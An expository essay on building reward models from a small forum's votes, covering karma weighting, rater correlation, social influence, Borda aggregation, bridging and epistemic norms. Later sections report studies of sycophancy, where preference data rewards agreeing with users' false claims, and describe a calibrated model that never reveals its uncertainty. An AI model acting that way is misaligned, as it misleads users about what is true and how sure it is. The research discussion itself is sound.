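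Some forums deliberately concentrate voting power. On LessWrong, members earn karma when others upvote them, and their votes count for more as their karma grows. According to a table by jimrandomh and others, a normal vote is worth 1 point from a new member and 2 from someone with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth 1 point from a new member, 6 at 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000.

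If the invented forum adopted this table and only its regulars had 1,000 karma, their share of the voting power would rise from 70% to 82%, and the effective number of raters would fall from 24 to about 18. If the regulars always cast strong votes and nobody else did, their share would be 93% and the effective number of raters would be about 14.

EigenKarma, a volunteer-built prototype, weights votes differently for each viewer. If Ana upvotes Ben, his votes count for more in the scores Ana sees, and so, to a lesser extent, do the votes of people Ben has upvoted. There is no overall score, so a developer who wanted training labels from EigenKarma would have to choose whose scores to use, which at least makes the choice of judges explicit. Newcomers would have no say if nobody in that person's network had upvoted them.

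The argument for weighting is that heavy contributors may be better judges. They know the subject and the forum's standards, and they are unlikely to be trolls or fake accounts. *weighted voting delenda est*, a LessWrong post, attacks weighted voting on the grounds that it makes everyone believe well-known members are right, whether or not they are. In the discussion, one defender of weighting wanted "the people who've proven themselves to have more say". Another commenter replied that the post had offered no evidence that high-karma members judge worse than others, and that if they judge better, weighting could still be worthwhile. A member who believed they had first proposed weighted voting on LessWrong now considered this false authority a big downside, though not necessarily a decisive one.

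Karma is an imperfect measure of judgement because it accumulates. Someone who writes 1,000 adequate comments can end up with more of it than someone who writes 20 excellent ones. The Effective Altruism Forum has a similar system. In *revisiting the karma system*, a member of that forum reports having votes worth 5 points after fewer than a dozen top-level posts, and worries that concentrated karma encourages groupthink. Karma is also somewhat circular, since members earn it by pleasing the people who already have it.

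Weighting may not change the results much. When LessWrong members voted on the best posts of 2020, those with at least 1,000 karma chose a different winner from voters as a whole, but the two top tens were nearly the same. Both groups included the high-karma members, so some agreement was inevitable.

The size of the weights implies how much more accurate the heavy voters should be, and this can be tested. If voters make independent mistakes, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each person by the logarithm of their odds of being right. Suppose a new member picks the better of two replies 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. To deserve twice the weight, another member would need odds of 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which means being right 69% of the time. An experienced baker could plausibly do that. Six times the weight would require being right 92% of the time, and sixteen times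 would require 99.8%.

Strong votes are also meant to show how strongly a member feels, so accuracy isn't their only justification. But a new member's strong vote is worth 1 point regardless of how they feel.

A forum could measure accuracy directly by asking both groups to judge pairs of replies with the names and scores hidden. Each pair needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on the forum's opinion, such as one that someone can check by baking the loaf. About 350 judgements from each group, or about 30 from each of the 12 regulars, would usually be enough to tell 70% accuracy from 60%. If the regulars are no more accurate than everyone else, there is little reason for them to have extra influence.

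### Caps and reweighting

A developer can limit the regulars' influence by capping the number of ratings used from each person. The table shows the results of applying several caps to the members' 7,200 choices between the assistant's answers.

| Most choices used per person | Choices kept | Effective number of raters | Shorter answer wins | Score for being shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 7,200 | 24 | 68% | 0.75 |
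| 200 | 4,560 | 40 | 61% | 0.45 |
| 60 | 2,880 | 96 | 50% | 0 |
| 20 | 2,400 | 120 | 44% | −0.24 |

The strictest cap gives every member equal weight but discards two thirds of the data. The cap of 60 discards nearly as much and produces a reward model whose scores don't depend on length, which is closer to what most members want than the uncapped result. But if the regulars are better judges, both caps discard the best choices.

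Reweighting avoids only a little of the waste, because choices with tiny weights add little information. The developer keeps all 7,200 choices but counts each choice by a regular as 1/21 of a choice by an ordinary member, so that everyone has the same total weight. The shorter answer again wins 44% of the time. The formula for the effective number of raters can also be applied to choices, using each choice's weight divided by the total weight as its share. It gives about 2,650 effective choices, only about 10% more than the strictest cap kept.

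The developer can also try to learn the weights from the data. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability while training the policy model. It alternates between estimating which labels are probably right and using the result to update the reliability estimates. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, it rated most of them as highly reliable and gave less weight to a sizeable minority. The resulting models did better on a standard test of chatbot answers than models trained without the weights.

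This could backfire on a forum with a dominant clique. The model has no correct answers to check against, so it estimates each person's reliability from how well their labels fit the pattern in everyone else's. If 12 people supply 70% of the labels, they largely determine that pattern, and the method might treat the other 108 people as unreliable because their labels don't fit it. Capping the number of labels from each regular first would reduce this risk.

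All of these remedies require knowing who cast each vote, so the developer has to apply them to the vote log before making the pairs.

Caps on ratings per person work badly when each item has few ratings. A cap of 100 ratings per person on Simulacra Aesthetic Captions would have kept at most about 27,000 of its roughly 176,000 ratings. Most of its images had only one rating, so most would have been left with none, and the project would have needed more volunteers to rate them again.

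## Homogeneity and the question of whose preferences count

Capping the regulars' votes gives all 120 members equal weight, but it can't correct for a taste they share. If nearly every member likes terse answers, the labels will still favour terse answers.

### How little similar raters add

Rater correlation is the degree to which raters' errors go in the same direction. Suppose N equally active members score replies, their errors are typically the same size, and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ. Their average score is then as accurate as the average from this many independent raters:

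N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With 120 members and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 120 / 24.8, or about 4.8.

The formula follows from how errors cancel when ratings are averaged. If each rater's error has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The average of N errors with pairwise correlation ρ has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, which never falls below ρσ². Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula. It also shows that n can't exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.2, a group of similar people is equivalent to at most 5 independent raters, however many join.

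| Equally active members | Worth at a correlation of 0.05 | Worth at a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 120 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| 240 | 18.5 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

At the higher correlation, 12 members are worth 3.8 independent raters, and the other 108 together add about one more. Uneven voting makes little difference by comparison. If 12 people cast 70% of the votes, the invented forum is worth about 4.3 independent raters, so equal participation would add only about half a rater. Adding five outsiders whose errors were unrelated to each other's and to the forum's would roughly double the forum's worth, if the developer weighted the two groups suitably.

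The formula needs the correlation between the raters' errors, which are much harder to observe than their scores. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which AI system had produced them, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57. Using 0.57 in the formula would wrongly count the three experts as 1.4 raters, because scores can match without any shared error, as those of three perfect judges would. To estimate the correlation between errors, a developer needs an outside standard to compare the scores with.

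Majority votes have a similar ceiling. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a group's majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that each voter has a better than even chance of being right and that voters make their mistakes independently. With 121 such voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time.

Now suppose the voters share some misconceptions. On 80% of questions each voter is right 71% of the time, and on the other 20%, where a misconception applies, each is right only 16% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, and the correlation between voters is about 0.2. But the majority gets nearly all the misconception questions wrong, so it is right on only 80% of questions, and adding similar voters wouldn't help.

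### When members influence each other

People can also become more alike by seeing each other's answers. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) reports an experiment with 144 people in which even mild social influence could spoil a group's advantage on simple estimation tasks. The estimates became less diverse but the group's error did not shrink, and the truth tended to end up near the edge of their range. People also grew more confident as their estimates converged, although they were no more accurate.

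Becker and Brackbill reply that influence can reliably improve a group's judgement if the network is decentralised. In its summary of the experiments, *On the graph theory of majority illusions* explains that everyone in a decentralised network has the same number of connections, while in a centralised one a few people have far more than the rest.

Influence can make a group's average more accurate when people who are closer to the truth are also more stubborn. Suppose the right answer is 100, and Ana guesses 100, Ben 130 and Carl 160, for an average of 130. If Ana keeps her guess and the other two move halfway to the average, Ben stays at 130, Carl drops to 145, and the new average is 125. If Carl were the forum's most admired baker and the other two moved towards him instead, the average would move further from 100.

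Both sides may be right about different groups. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, and found that the effect depended on the combination of how centralised the network was and how people's initial estimates were distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already used a mathematical model to argue that it makes no sense to ask whether influence is good or bad in general, because the answer depends on the group's starting diversity and accuracy.

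A like-minded forum with a few dominant regulars is probably in the bad part of that range. If Ana had guessed 150 like everyone else, nobody could have pulled the average towards 100. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that people in a crowd that starts out biased move towards the most common answers and come to feel that they agree. The answer they agree on can still be far from the truth.

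All of these experiments used questions with correct answers. When people vote on which of two replies is better, there is often no correct answer, so it is less obvious what counts as an error.

### An error for whom?

Suppose the forum's members prefer recipes in grams to recipes in cups 80% of the time, while home bakers as a whole prefer grams 35% of the time. A reward model trained on the forum's votes scores grams 1.39 higher than cups, while one trained on home bakers' votes scores grams 0.62 lower.

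Both reward models accurately reflect the preferences of the people who voted. If the assistant is for the forum, the developer wants the model to learn the forum's preference for grams. That preference becomes an error only if the developer uses the votes to build an assistant for home bakers in general. Home bakers are then the target population, meaning the people whose preferences the model is meant to serve, and the forum's shared preference biases every label about units in the same direction.

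The correlation between raters can be high for one purpose and low for another, even when the votes are the same. A developer therefore can't say how many independent raters the forum is equivalent to before deciding whom the assistant is for.

This applies to tastes more than to facts. If every member believes that a loaf is done as soon as the crust turns brown, they will upvote advice that leaves the middle raw. Those votes are mistaken even if the forum is the target population, because the members want bread that is baked through.

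### The case for a small community

A developer can defend training on a small community's votes by saying that its members are experts, that they are the audience, or that they agreed to it. Each defense also requires an assumption about what the votes are useful for.

Expertise is the most natural premise for the bread forum. Its members can tell when a dough is too dry, which most people hired to rate chatbot answers can't do. But their votes also cover matters outside their expertise. Knowing about dough doesn't give them special authority on whether a beginner would rather read grams or cups, or whether an answer needs a joke about Martin, and a single upvote covers both the advice and the joke. Experts can also misjudge what a beginner will understand. A developer could partly address these problems by using the members' votes only for pairs in which the replies give conflicting advice.

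Under the audience premise, homogeneity is an advantage. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) argues that a single standard for everyone sidelines minority norms and a separate model for every individual is too expensive, so a model for each community is a sensible compromise. But no community is perfectly uniform. If 80% of members prefer grams, a policy model trained hard on the resulting scores will use grams nearly every time, and the other 20% will rarely get what they want. Kumar and colleagues warn that models trained on one community's preferences could reinforce echo chambers, pick up its stereotypes and alienate members who disagree with the majority. The people who vote may also differ from the many who only read. And if the developer later offers the assistant to the public, the premise will no longer hold, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

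Consent is strongest when members knowingly rate answers to build their own assistant. A member who upvoted a friend's sourdough in 2019 did not agree to that. Kumar and colleagues used public Reddit data, reportedly gathered within the site's terms, but they still see privacy risks. A model that has learned a community's preferences might reveal sensitive things about its members' beliefs, and if someone later deletes a comment, it may be impossible to remove its influence from the model. Even full consent from the voters only permits the developer to use their votes. The assistant's users may be other people, who gave no consent and whose tastes the votes may not reflect.

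### Training a model for one subreddit

In 2024 Kumar and colleagues tested the audience premise. They trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B, on Reddit votes, with the subreddit's name in front of each question so the model could learn each community's tastes. Then they had it answer questions both with the correct name and with a random one from the same topic group, and asked GPT-4 to guess which answer would get more upvotes in the real subreddit.

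If the community's name made no difference, answers written for the wrong community would have won half the time. They won 41% of comparisons in politics and 48% in finance, with history, science and gender in between, so the effect is real but modest. The wrong community was often a similar one, such as another politics subreddit, which would reduce the difference. The name also helped less when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the question alone, which is possible for many questions. Adding the name to a reward model raised its accuracy by at most about one percentage point, from 63.3% to 64.5% in the gender subreddits and from 66.1% to 66.2% in science.

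No community members judged the wrong-community answers. The human part of the study compared the model that used subreddit names with one trained on the same votes without them, in eight subreddits. The team couldn't recruit enough real members, so it hired people who resembled them, 58% of whom used the subreddit at least occasionally, and asked them to predict which answer would get more upvotes. These raters favoured the model that used subreddit names in 46.5% of cases and the other model in 37.1%. GPT-4 agreed with the raters' majority 69.8% of the time. It is a reasonable stand-in for members of a well-known subreddit, but would be a poor one for members of a forum it had never encountered.

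Lin and Wei's benchmark measures this more broadly, with 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits. A model gets a profile of the community and does one of four tasks: pick the reply the community liked best, predict how its approval was divided among the replies, write a reply that would fit in, or identify which community a set of votes came from.

DeepSeek-V3, the best of the 17 models tested, picked the favourite reply 40% of the time. There were four replies to choose from on average, so guessing would get about 25%. GPT-4o matched votes to the right community 84% of the time, so a model can apparently recognise a community from its votes without being able to predict them. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

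Accuracy was lowest in subreddits with few subscribers. This is discouraging for a forum of 120 people, but it also means that the forum's votes could give a model information it lacks. Raw conversations from the community helped models more than a summary did.

Predicting how approval was divided is useful because it avoids treating the community as a single unit, which Kumar and colleagues had to do. But Reddit publishes only net scores, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the upvotes and downvotes behind them. A reply's share of approval may also partly reflect how many people saw it.

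### What a small field's agreement shows

The expertise premise faces its hardest test when nobody can look up the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. It uses experienced researchers' preferences as the standard.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers through a fellowship programme and a research centre. The researchers had six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team compared each person's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This was a good precaution, since two people who have just talked may agree only because one persuaded the other.

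| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final 92 pairs, with strong confidence and scores at least two points apart | 77% |

The 77% agreement, compared with 50% expected by chance, describes a selection of especially clear preferences. Discussion raised agreement only when the researcher whose preference the team was checking felt strongly confident. The 77% also depends on how the team cut the list from 166 pairs to 92, since random versions of the main cut gave between 70% and 82%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and four supplied none, so the effective number of raters is about 3.5.

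Low agreement also occurs outside AI safety. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students who had reviewed papers compared pairs of proposals in their own field. When one proposal came from a published paper and the other from a model, they were unanimous on only 5–12% of pairs.

If two researchers are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. But if researchers in the field share a blind spot that affects 30% of pairs, and each picks the worse proposal on 87% of those pairs, the two would still agree 77% of the time. Each would then be right on only 65% of all pairs, and someone who saw only the labels couldn't tell this case from the first.

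The design of the study probably encouraged a common outlook. The proposals derived from 93 originals written by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, and the selection process favoured those that resembled the originals. The raters had instructions to score as if they were mentors in Anthropic's fellowship programme. An unorthodox proposal had little chance of reaching the raters, and even a good one might have scored badly.

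On the other hand, a strong shared leaning would have made the researchers agree more from the start. Their initial agreement rate of 53% is therefore decent evidence that on a typical pair they had neither a common bias nor a common ability to see which proposal was better. They may just have had too little time, with 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

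Recordings of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Better procedures or more raters could fix those problems. In 23% they had different expectations about how the world works, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments might eventually settle those disagreements. In another 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which experiments can't resolve and a majority vote would only hide.

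The labels are a useful guide to what researchers in this part of the field would prefer, though Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their ten researchers may not represent others in AI safety. The labels don't show whether the preferred proposals would do more to prevent harm. Finding out would require carrying out some of the less preferred proposals too.

### Pooling groups without labels

A developer worried about one group's leaning might add votes from other groups. This makes the data more representative, but if the data don't record which group each vote came from, the reward model has to combine conflicting preferences into one score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything, such as a voter's identity, that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model.

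They proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. The proof assumes unlimited data with every pair equally common. For a set of responses A:

BC(a) = (1 / |A|) × Σ p(a, b), summed over every b in A

Here |A| is the number of responses and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which people prefer a to b, with a response scoring 0.5 against itself. A response's Borda count is therefore its average win rate.

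Suppose the bread forum pools its votes with a beginners' forum, and experienced bakers cast 60% of the total. Someone asks how to bake a first loaf and gets a recipe in grams, a recipe in cups and a suggestion to buy a bread machine. Experienced bakers rank them in that order. Beginners put cups first, the machine second and grams last.

| Reply | Against grams | Against cups | Against machine | Borda count | Reward model's score |
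|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grams | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 1.24 |
| Cups | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.55 |
| Machine | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |

When people compare the recipes in pairs, 60% prefer the recipe in grams to each of the others. Yet the model gives the recipe in cups the highest score and predicts that 58% of people prefer it to the one in grams. This happens because everyone prefers the cups recipe to the bread machine recipe, while only 60% prefer the grams recipe to it. The bread machine recipe is nobody's favourite, but without it in the data, the grams recipe would score highest.

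Cups may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developer never chose to compromise. The experienced bakers can also easily reverse the result by pretending to prefer the machine to cups. The win rate of cups against the machine then falls from 100% to 40%, the Borda count of cups falls to 0.43, and grams wins with 0.57. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Members of a small forum who talk every day would find it easy to coordinate this.

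The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% find it a slight nuisance and lose 1 point each, while 20% need it and gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points per user on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons. They proved that no method can reliably recover such averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

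They propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that people may be judging by different standards. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained one version of the model on each half separately, the text accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they mixed the halves, it accounted for only 53%. Data from a like-minded forum would produce narrow ranges and seem reliable, because the people who would disagree aren't there.

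### Rewarding agreement between opponents

The bridging algorithm that Twitter adopted after the Birdwatch pilot now runs Community Notes on X, as the site is now called. To find notes that appeal to both sides, it predicts each rating from a simple formula:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i(u) is how generously user u tends to rate, and i(n) is how helpful note n is. The last term multiplies the user's polarity, or position on the main line of disagreement, by the note's. The algorithm is not given any labels for who is on the left or right. It fits all these values to the ratings, so the polarities reflect whatever division best explains who liked what. The site shows a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.4.

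Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, μ is 0.2, all users have average generosity (zero), and the two sides have polarities of +1 and −1. A partisan note with a helpfulness of 0.3 and a polarity of 0.4 gets an average rating of 0.9 from one side and 0.1 from the other. A neutral note with a helpfulness of 0.5 and no polarity gets 0.7 from both. If 90 of 100 raters are on the first side, the partisan note has the higher overall average, at 0.82 against 0.70. But the neutral note has the higher helpfulness, and only it passes the threshold.

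A developer could use helpfulness in place of vote counts when forming preference pairs. In a homogeneous forum, however, the algorithm can't distinguish a good note from one that flatters the group. If everyone has a polarity of +1, everyone rates the partisan note 0.9, and a helpfulness of 0.7 with no polarity explains those ratings as well as the true helpfulness of 0.3 and polarity of 0.4. The algorithm might instead divide members by some other difference, such as whether they use sourdough or packaged yeast, and favour replies that both groups like. Those replies could still be full of jargon that puts off outsiders.

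A few dissenters don't solve the problem of homogeneity. If five of the 120 members usually disagree with the rest, a reply's helpfulness depends heavily on what those five think of it. But if 14 random members rate each reply, about half the replies get no rating from any of the five.

The developer could instead recruit outsiders to rate the same replies as the members. Bridging would then favour replies that both groups like, but it would lose some of the expertise that made the forum attractive. If only experienced bakers can see that an answer is right, the two groups will rate it differently and the algorithm will give it a lower score.

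## Epistemic norms and what communities reward as good reasoning

Members of a forum can share epistemic norms as well as preferences about style, such as a taste for terse answers. Epistemic norms are shared standards for what counts as evidence, how to express certainty and how to disagree. On a bread forum, for example, members might expect anyone who recommends an unusual method to have tried it, and vote down advice copied from a book.

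Epistemic norms can be good or bad. A baking forum's norm, for example, might be to believe whoever has been baking longest. A forum's reputation for careful argument is one of the better reasons to train on its votes, so it matters whether those votes actually reward careful argument.

### Norms, rules, style and beliefs

Suppose someone asks whether a sourdough starter will survive three weeks in the fridge, and gets three replies:

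- "Yes. Feed it twice when you get back."
- "Probably. Mine has survived four trips out of five."
- "Yes, according to this guide from a university food lab," with a link.

A busy help board might prefer the first reply, a forum that values stated uncertainty might prefer the second, and a forum that demands sources might prefer the third. Members of all three could hold the same belief about starters and still vote differently because their norms differ.

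Norms and beliefs are harder to separate within a single forum, because members usually think the replies they agree with are also well argued. But if they rate a well-sourced argument for a claim they reject above a sloppy argument for one they accept, they are applying a standard of evidence.

"Four out of five of my starters made it" and "I've had an 80% survival rate (n = 5)" give the same evidence with the same confidence, so a forum that strongly prefers the second is rewarding its style.

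A rule is something moderators have written down and can enforce. Forums often have norms that no rule covers. Goyal and colleagues found subreddits whose written rules left out most of what earned votes. Forums can also have rules that aren't norms, such as a sidebar rule to cite sources that nobody minds people breaking. A developer who wants to know a forum's norms therefore has to look at its votes.

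### How 45 subreddits weigh the same attributes

Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, compared what predicts votes in different subreddits. They chose 19 attributes: nine aspects of communication, such as formality, directness and humour, and ten values from a standard psychological list, such as tradition and achievement. They used a large language model to rewrite comments with more or less of one attribute while keeping the meaning, then trained small models on these rewrites to recognise each attribute. Finally, they trained a model to predict which of two comments had more net votes. This model learned how much weight to give each attribute in each community.

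Of the 45 subreddits, the model gave verbosity the most weight in r/AskHistorians and the least in r/NoStupidQuestions. It gave directness the least weight in r/AskHistorians. These weights fit what Li and colleagues describe as r/AskHistorians' standard of comprehensive, well-researched answers. The contrast with r/NoStupidQuestions, a forum for quick questions, is what one would expect if the two communities had different norms.

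Verbosity is a poor measure of research, though, because citing sources makes an answer longer, but so does rambling. The correlation between verbosity and preference in r/AskHistorians was only 0.12, so it accounted for about 1.4% of the variation (0.12²). None of the 19 attributes covers sources, evidence or factual accuracy. The team acknowledges that accuracy can also affect preferences, and warns against treating the learned weights as objective truths about a community.

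The attributes didn't improve the predictions much either. Across the 45 subreddits, average accuracy was 83.7% without them and 84.9% with all 19. When the team trained the model on comments from 2022 and tested it on comments from January 2023, accuracy fell to 69.3%. Norms are unlikely to change that quickly, so part of the model's success probably came from things that change faster, such as which topics were popular at the time.

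### Confident answers and hedged ones

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding attributes in preference data instead of choosing them in advance. They applied it to seven datasets, including the Stanford Human Preferences pairs from Reddit.

The researchers first converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's in each pair. Because people can't read these differences directly, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference with a few features from a fixed list. The list had 32 features for each dataset, and about four were active in a typical pair.

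A language model then read five pairs in which a feature was especially strong and described how the responses differed, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, another model used it to label 300 other pairs. The team kept the feature only if these labels matched the feature's values better than chance.

In the last step, they estimated how each feature was related to people's choices:

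P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β × z + γ × d)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, positive if A has more of it and negative if B does, and d is the difference in word count. The regression fits α, β and γ to the labels. It includes d so that a feature doesn't appear to matter just because it makes responses longer. The table gives the resulting change in win rate, in percentage points.

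| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | A joke instead of advice | +3 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
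| Community Alignment | "It depends on your preferences and circumstances" | +1 |

An effect of 8 points means that when only one of two Reddit replies is definitive, it wins about 54% of the time and loses 46%. The best-fitting score for being definitive is the natural logarithm of 54/46, or about 0.16. This bonus is small compared with the 1.39 for a reply that wins 80% of the time, but it runs counter to a norm of stating uncertainty.

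Reddit users aren't unusual in preferring answers that don't express uncertainty. In HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers compared an AI assistant's replies and showed an even stronger preference against uncertainty. However, the uncertainty feature in HH-RLHF combines honest doubt with dodging the question, and few people would want to reward dodging. In PRISM, people talked to AI models about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and they disfavored both definitive opinions and refusals to engage. Whether people like a firm answer seems to depend on what they asked.

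These are correlations. A definitive reply on Reddit may win because its writer knew the answer and so had less reason to hedge. As with jargon, a reward model can learn to score definitive replies higher whether or not the lack of hedging is why they won.

The team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so we can't tell from the results whether the confident replies were right. The Reddit figures combine 18 subreddits, so one that rewards careful qualification could be among them but outweighed by the rest.

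### Agreeing with the person who asked

A community's epistemic norms include how its members disagree, and the person asking a question is often wrong about something. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examines whether people prefer replies that agree with them. It defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, so agreeing with someone who is right doesn't count.

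An AI grader scored each response from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses the user's claim) and judged whether the claim was valid. In a test of 299 responses, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time on whether agreement with the user was inappropriate.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
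|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The difference between the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena gaps therefore comes almost entirely from how often the responses differed in agreeableness, not from how much people liked agreement.

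Much of the preference was for warranted agreement. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable response was favoured by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while people in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting matters, since visitors to Chatbot Arena may pick whatever they like, while in Community Alignment people in five countries compared responses as part of a study of values.

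A preference dataset can favor agreement overall even if its voters dislike misplaced agreement. Suppose people who ask about a problem with their bread are right about the cause 80% of the time. Replies that agree with the asker win 70% of comparisons when the asker is right and 40% when the asker is wrong. Agreement then wins 64% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4), which is a log-odds score of 0.58. A reward model that can't tell when the asker is wrong will learn only that agreement is good.

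None of the three datasets comes from a forum. A forum's voters are mostly bystanders with less at stake than the asker, so they might be more willing to reward a correction. The results of Movva and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They found that Reddit users favoured critical replies that emphasised negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked them. But the 120 members of the bread forum know the asker and may find it harder to upvote someone who tells her she is wrong.

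### How much of the verdict members could write down

A developer might try asking members to describe their standards and giving the description to an AI judge, instead of using their votes. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* measures how much this would lose, using 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, from forum answers to patents.

For each kind of judgement, the team built three predictors. One used only checks that a program can run, such as whether code compiles. Another added criteria stated in words, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps", which a language model applied to each text. The third was a model trained directly on the texts and the verdicts. The share of the verdict that words can capture is then:

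articulable share = (AUC with stated criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in r/WritingPrompts, the stated criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model reached 0.792. The articulable share is the stated criteria's gain over chance divided by the full model's, which is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%. For upvotes in r/Jokes, it was about 85%.

Community votes were the hardest verdicts to put into words, and experts' selections, such as prizes, were the easiest. The unexplained share also tended to grow with the number of people judging (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks), which is mildly encouraging for a forum of 120. But academic peer review had one of the largest unexplained shares, and the study suggests one possible reason is that small, insular groups set its standards and teach them through participation. The bread forum resembles those groups.

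The unexplained part could be good judgement that members can't describe, or it could be a liking for Martin's doorstop, which an AI looking for criteria might never list. The team removed the influence of features it identified as irrelevant, such as the time of posting, but doesn't claim to have shown that what remains is tacit knowledge.

On Mathematics Stack Exchange, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept (AUC of at most 0.55), while stated criteria, such as having a clear argument with no hidden assumptions, did somewhat better (about 0.65). Askers may still value correctness highly, because if nearly all the answers to a question are correct, they have to choose on something else, such as clarity. Reddit votes probably depend even less on accuracy. *KARMA* (2026), a project that trains reward models on these votes, gives humour, relevance,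 tone and situational appropriateness as examples of what they capture.

### Hedging as a badge

Members of a forum that prizes stated uncertainty upvote phrases such as "I think" and "I'm about 70% sure". According to *Hedged testimony*, a work of philosophy, adding "I think" to a statement weakens how forcefully the speaker backs it. Readers can use this information only if the speaker hedges the right statements, so upvotes for hedging don't necessarily make the forum the best source of preference data for an honest assistant.

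People are calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. In the example that Dorst, in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, uses for poor calibration, only 60% of the opinions that people hold with 80% confidence are true. (Dorst's own argument is that it takes more work than psychologists have done to get from there to the conclusion that people are irrational.)

Take four members who each make 200 claims about bread and are each right about 150 of them.

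| Member | Stated confidence | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% on 100 claims, 60% on the other 100 | 90 and 60 | 0.165 |
| Ben | 75% on every claim | 150 | 0.188 |
| Carl | 90% on 100 claims, 60% on the other 100 | 75 and 75 | 0.210 |
| Dora | 100% on every claim | 150 | 0.250 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. Ana and Carl hedge equally often and in the same words, so anyone who upvotes hedging will reward them equally, even though Carl hedges at random. Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his 75% doesn't help readers decide which of his claims to trust.

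A model can also be well calibrated without hedging. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a language model whose internal probabilities are perfectly calibrated but whose every response reads "The answer is X", so the user never learns which answers are uncertain.

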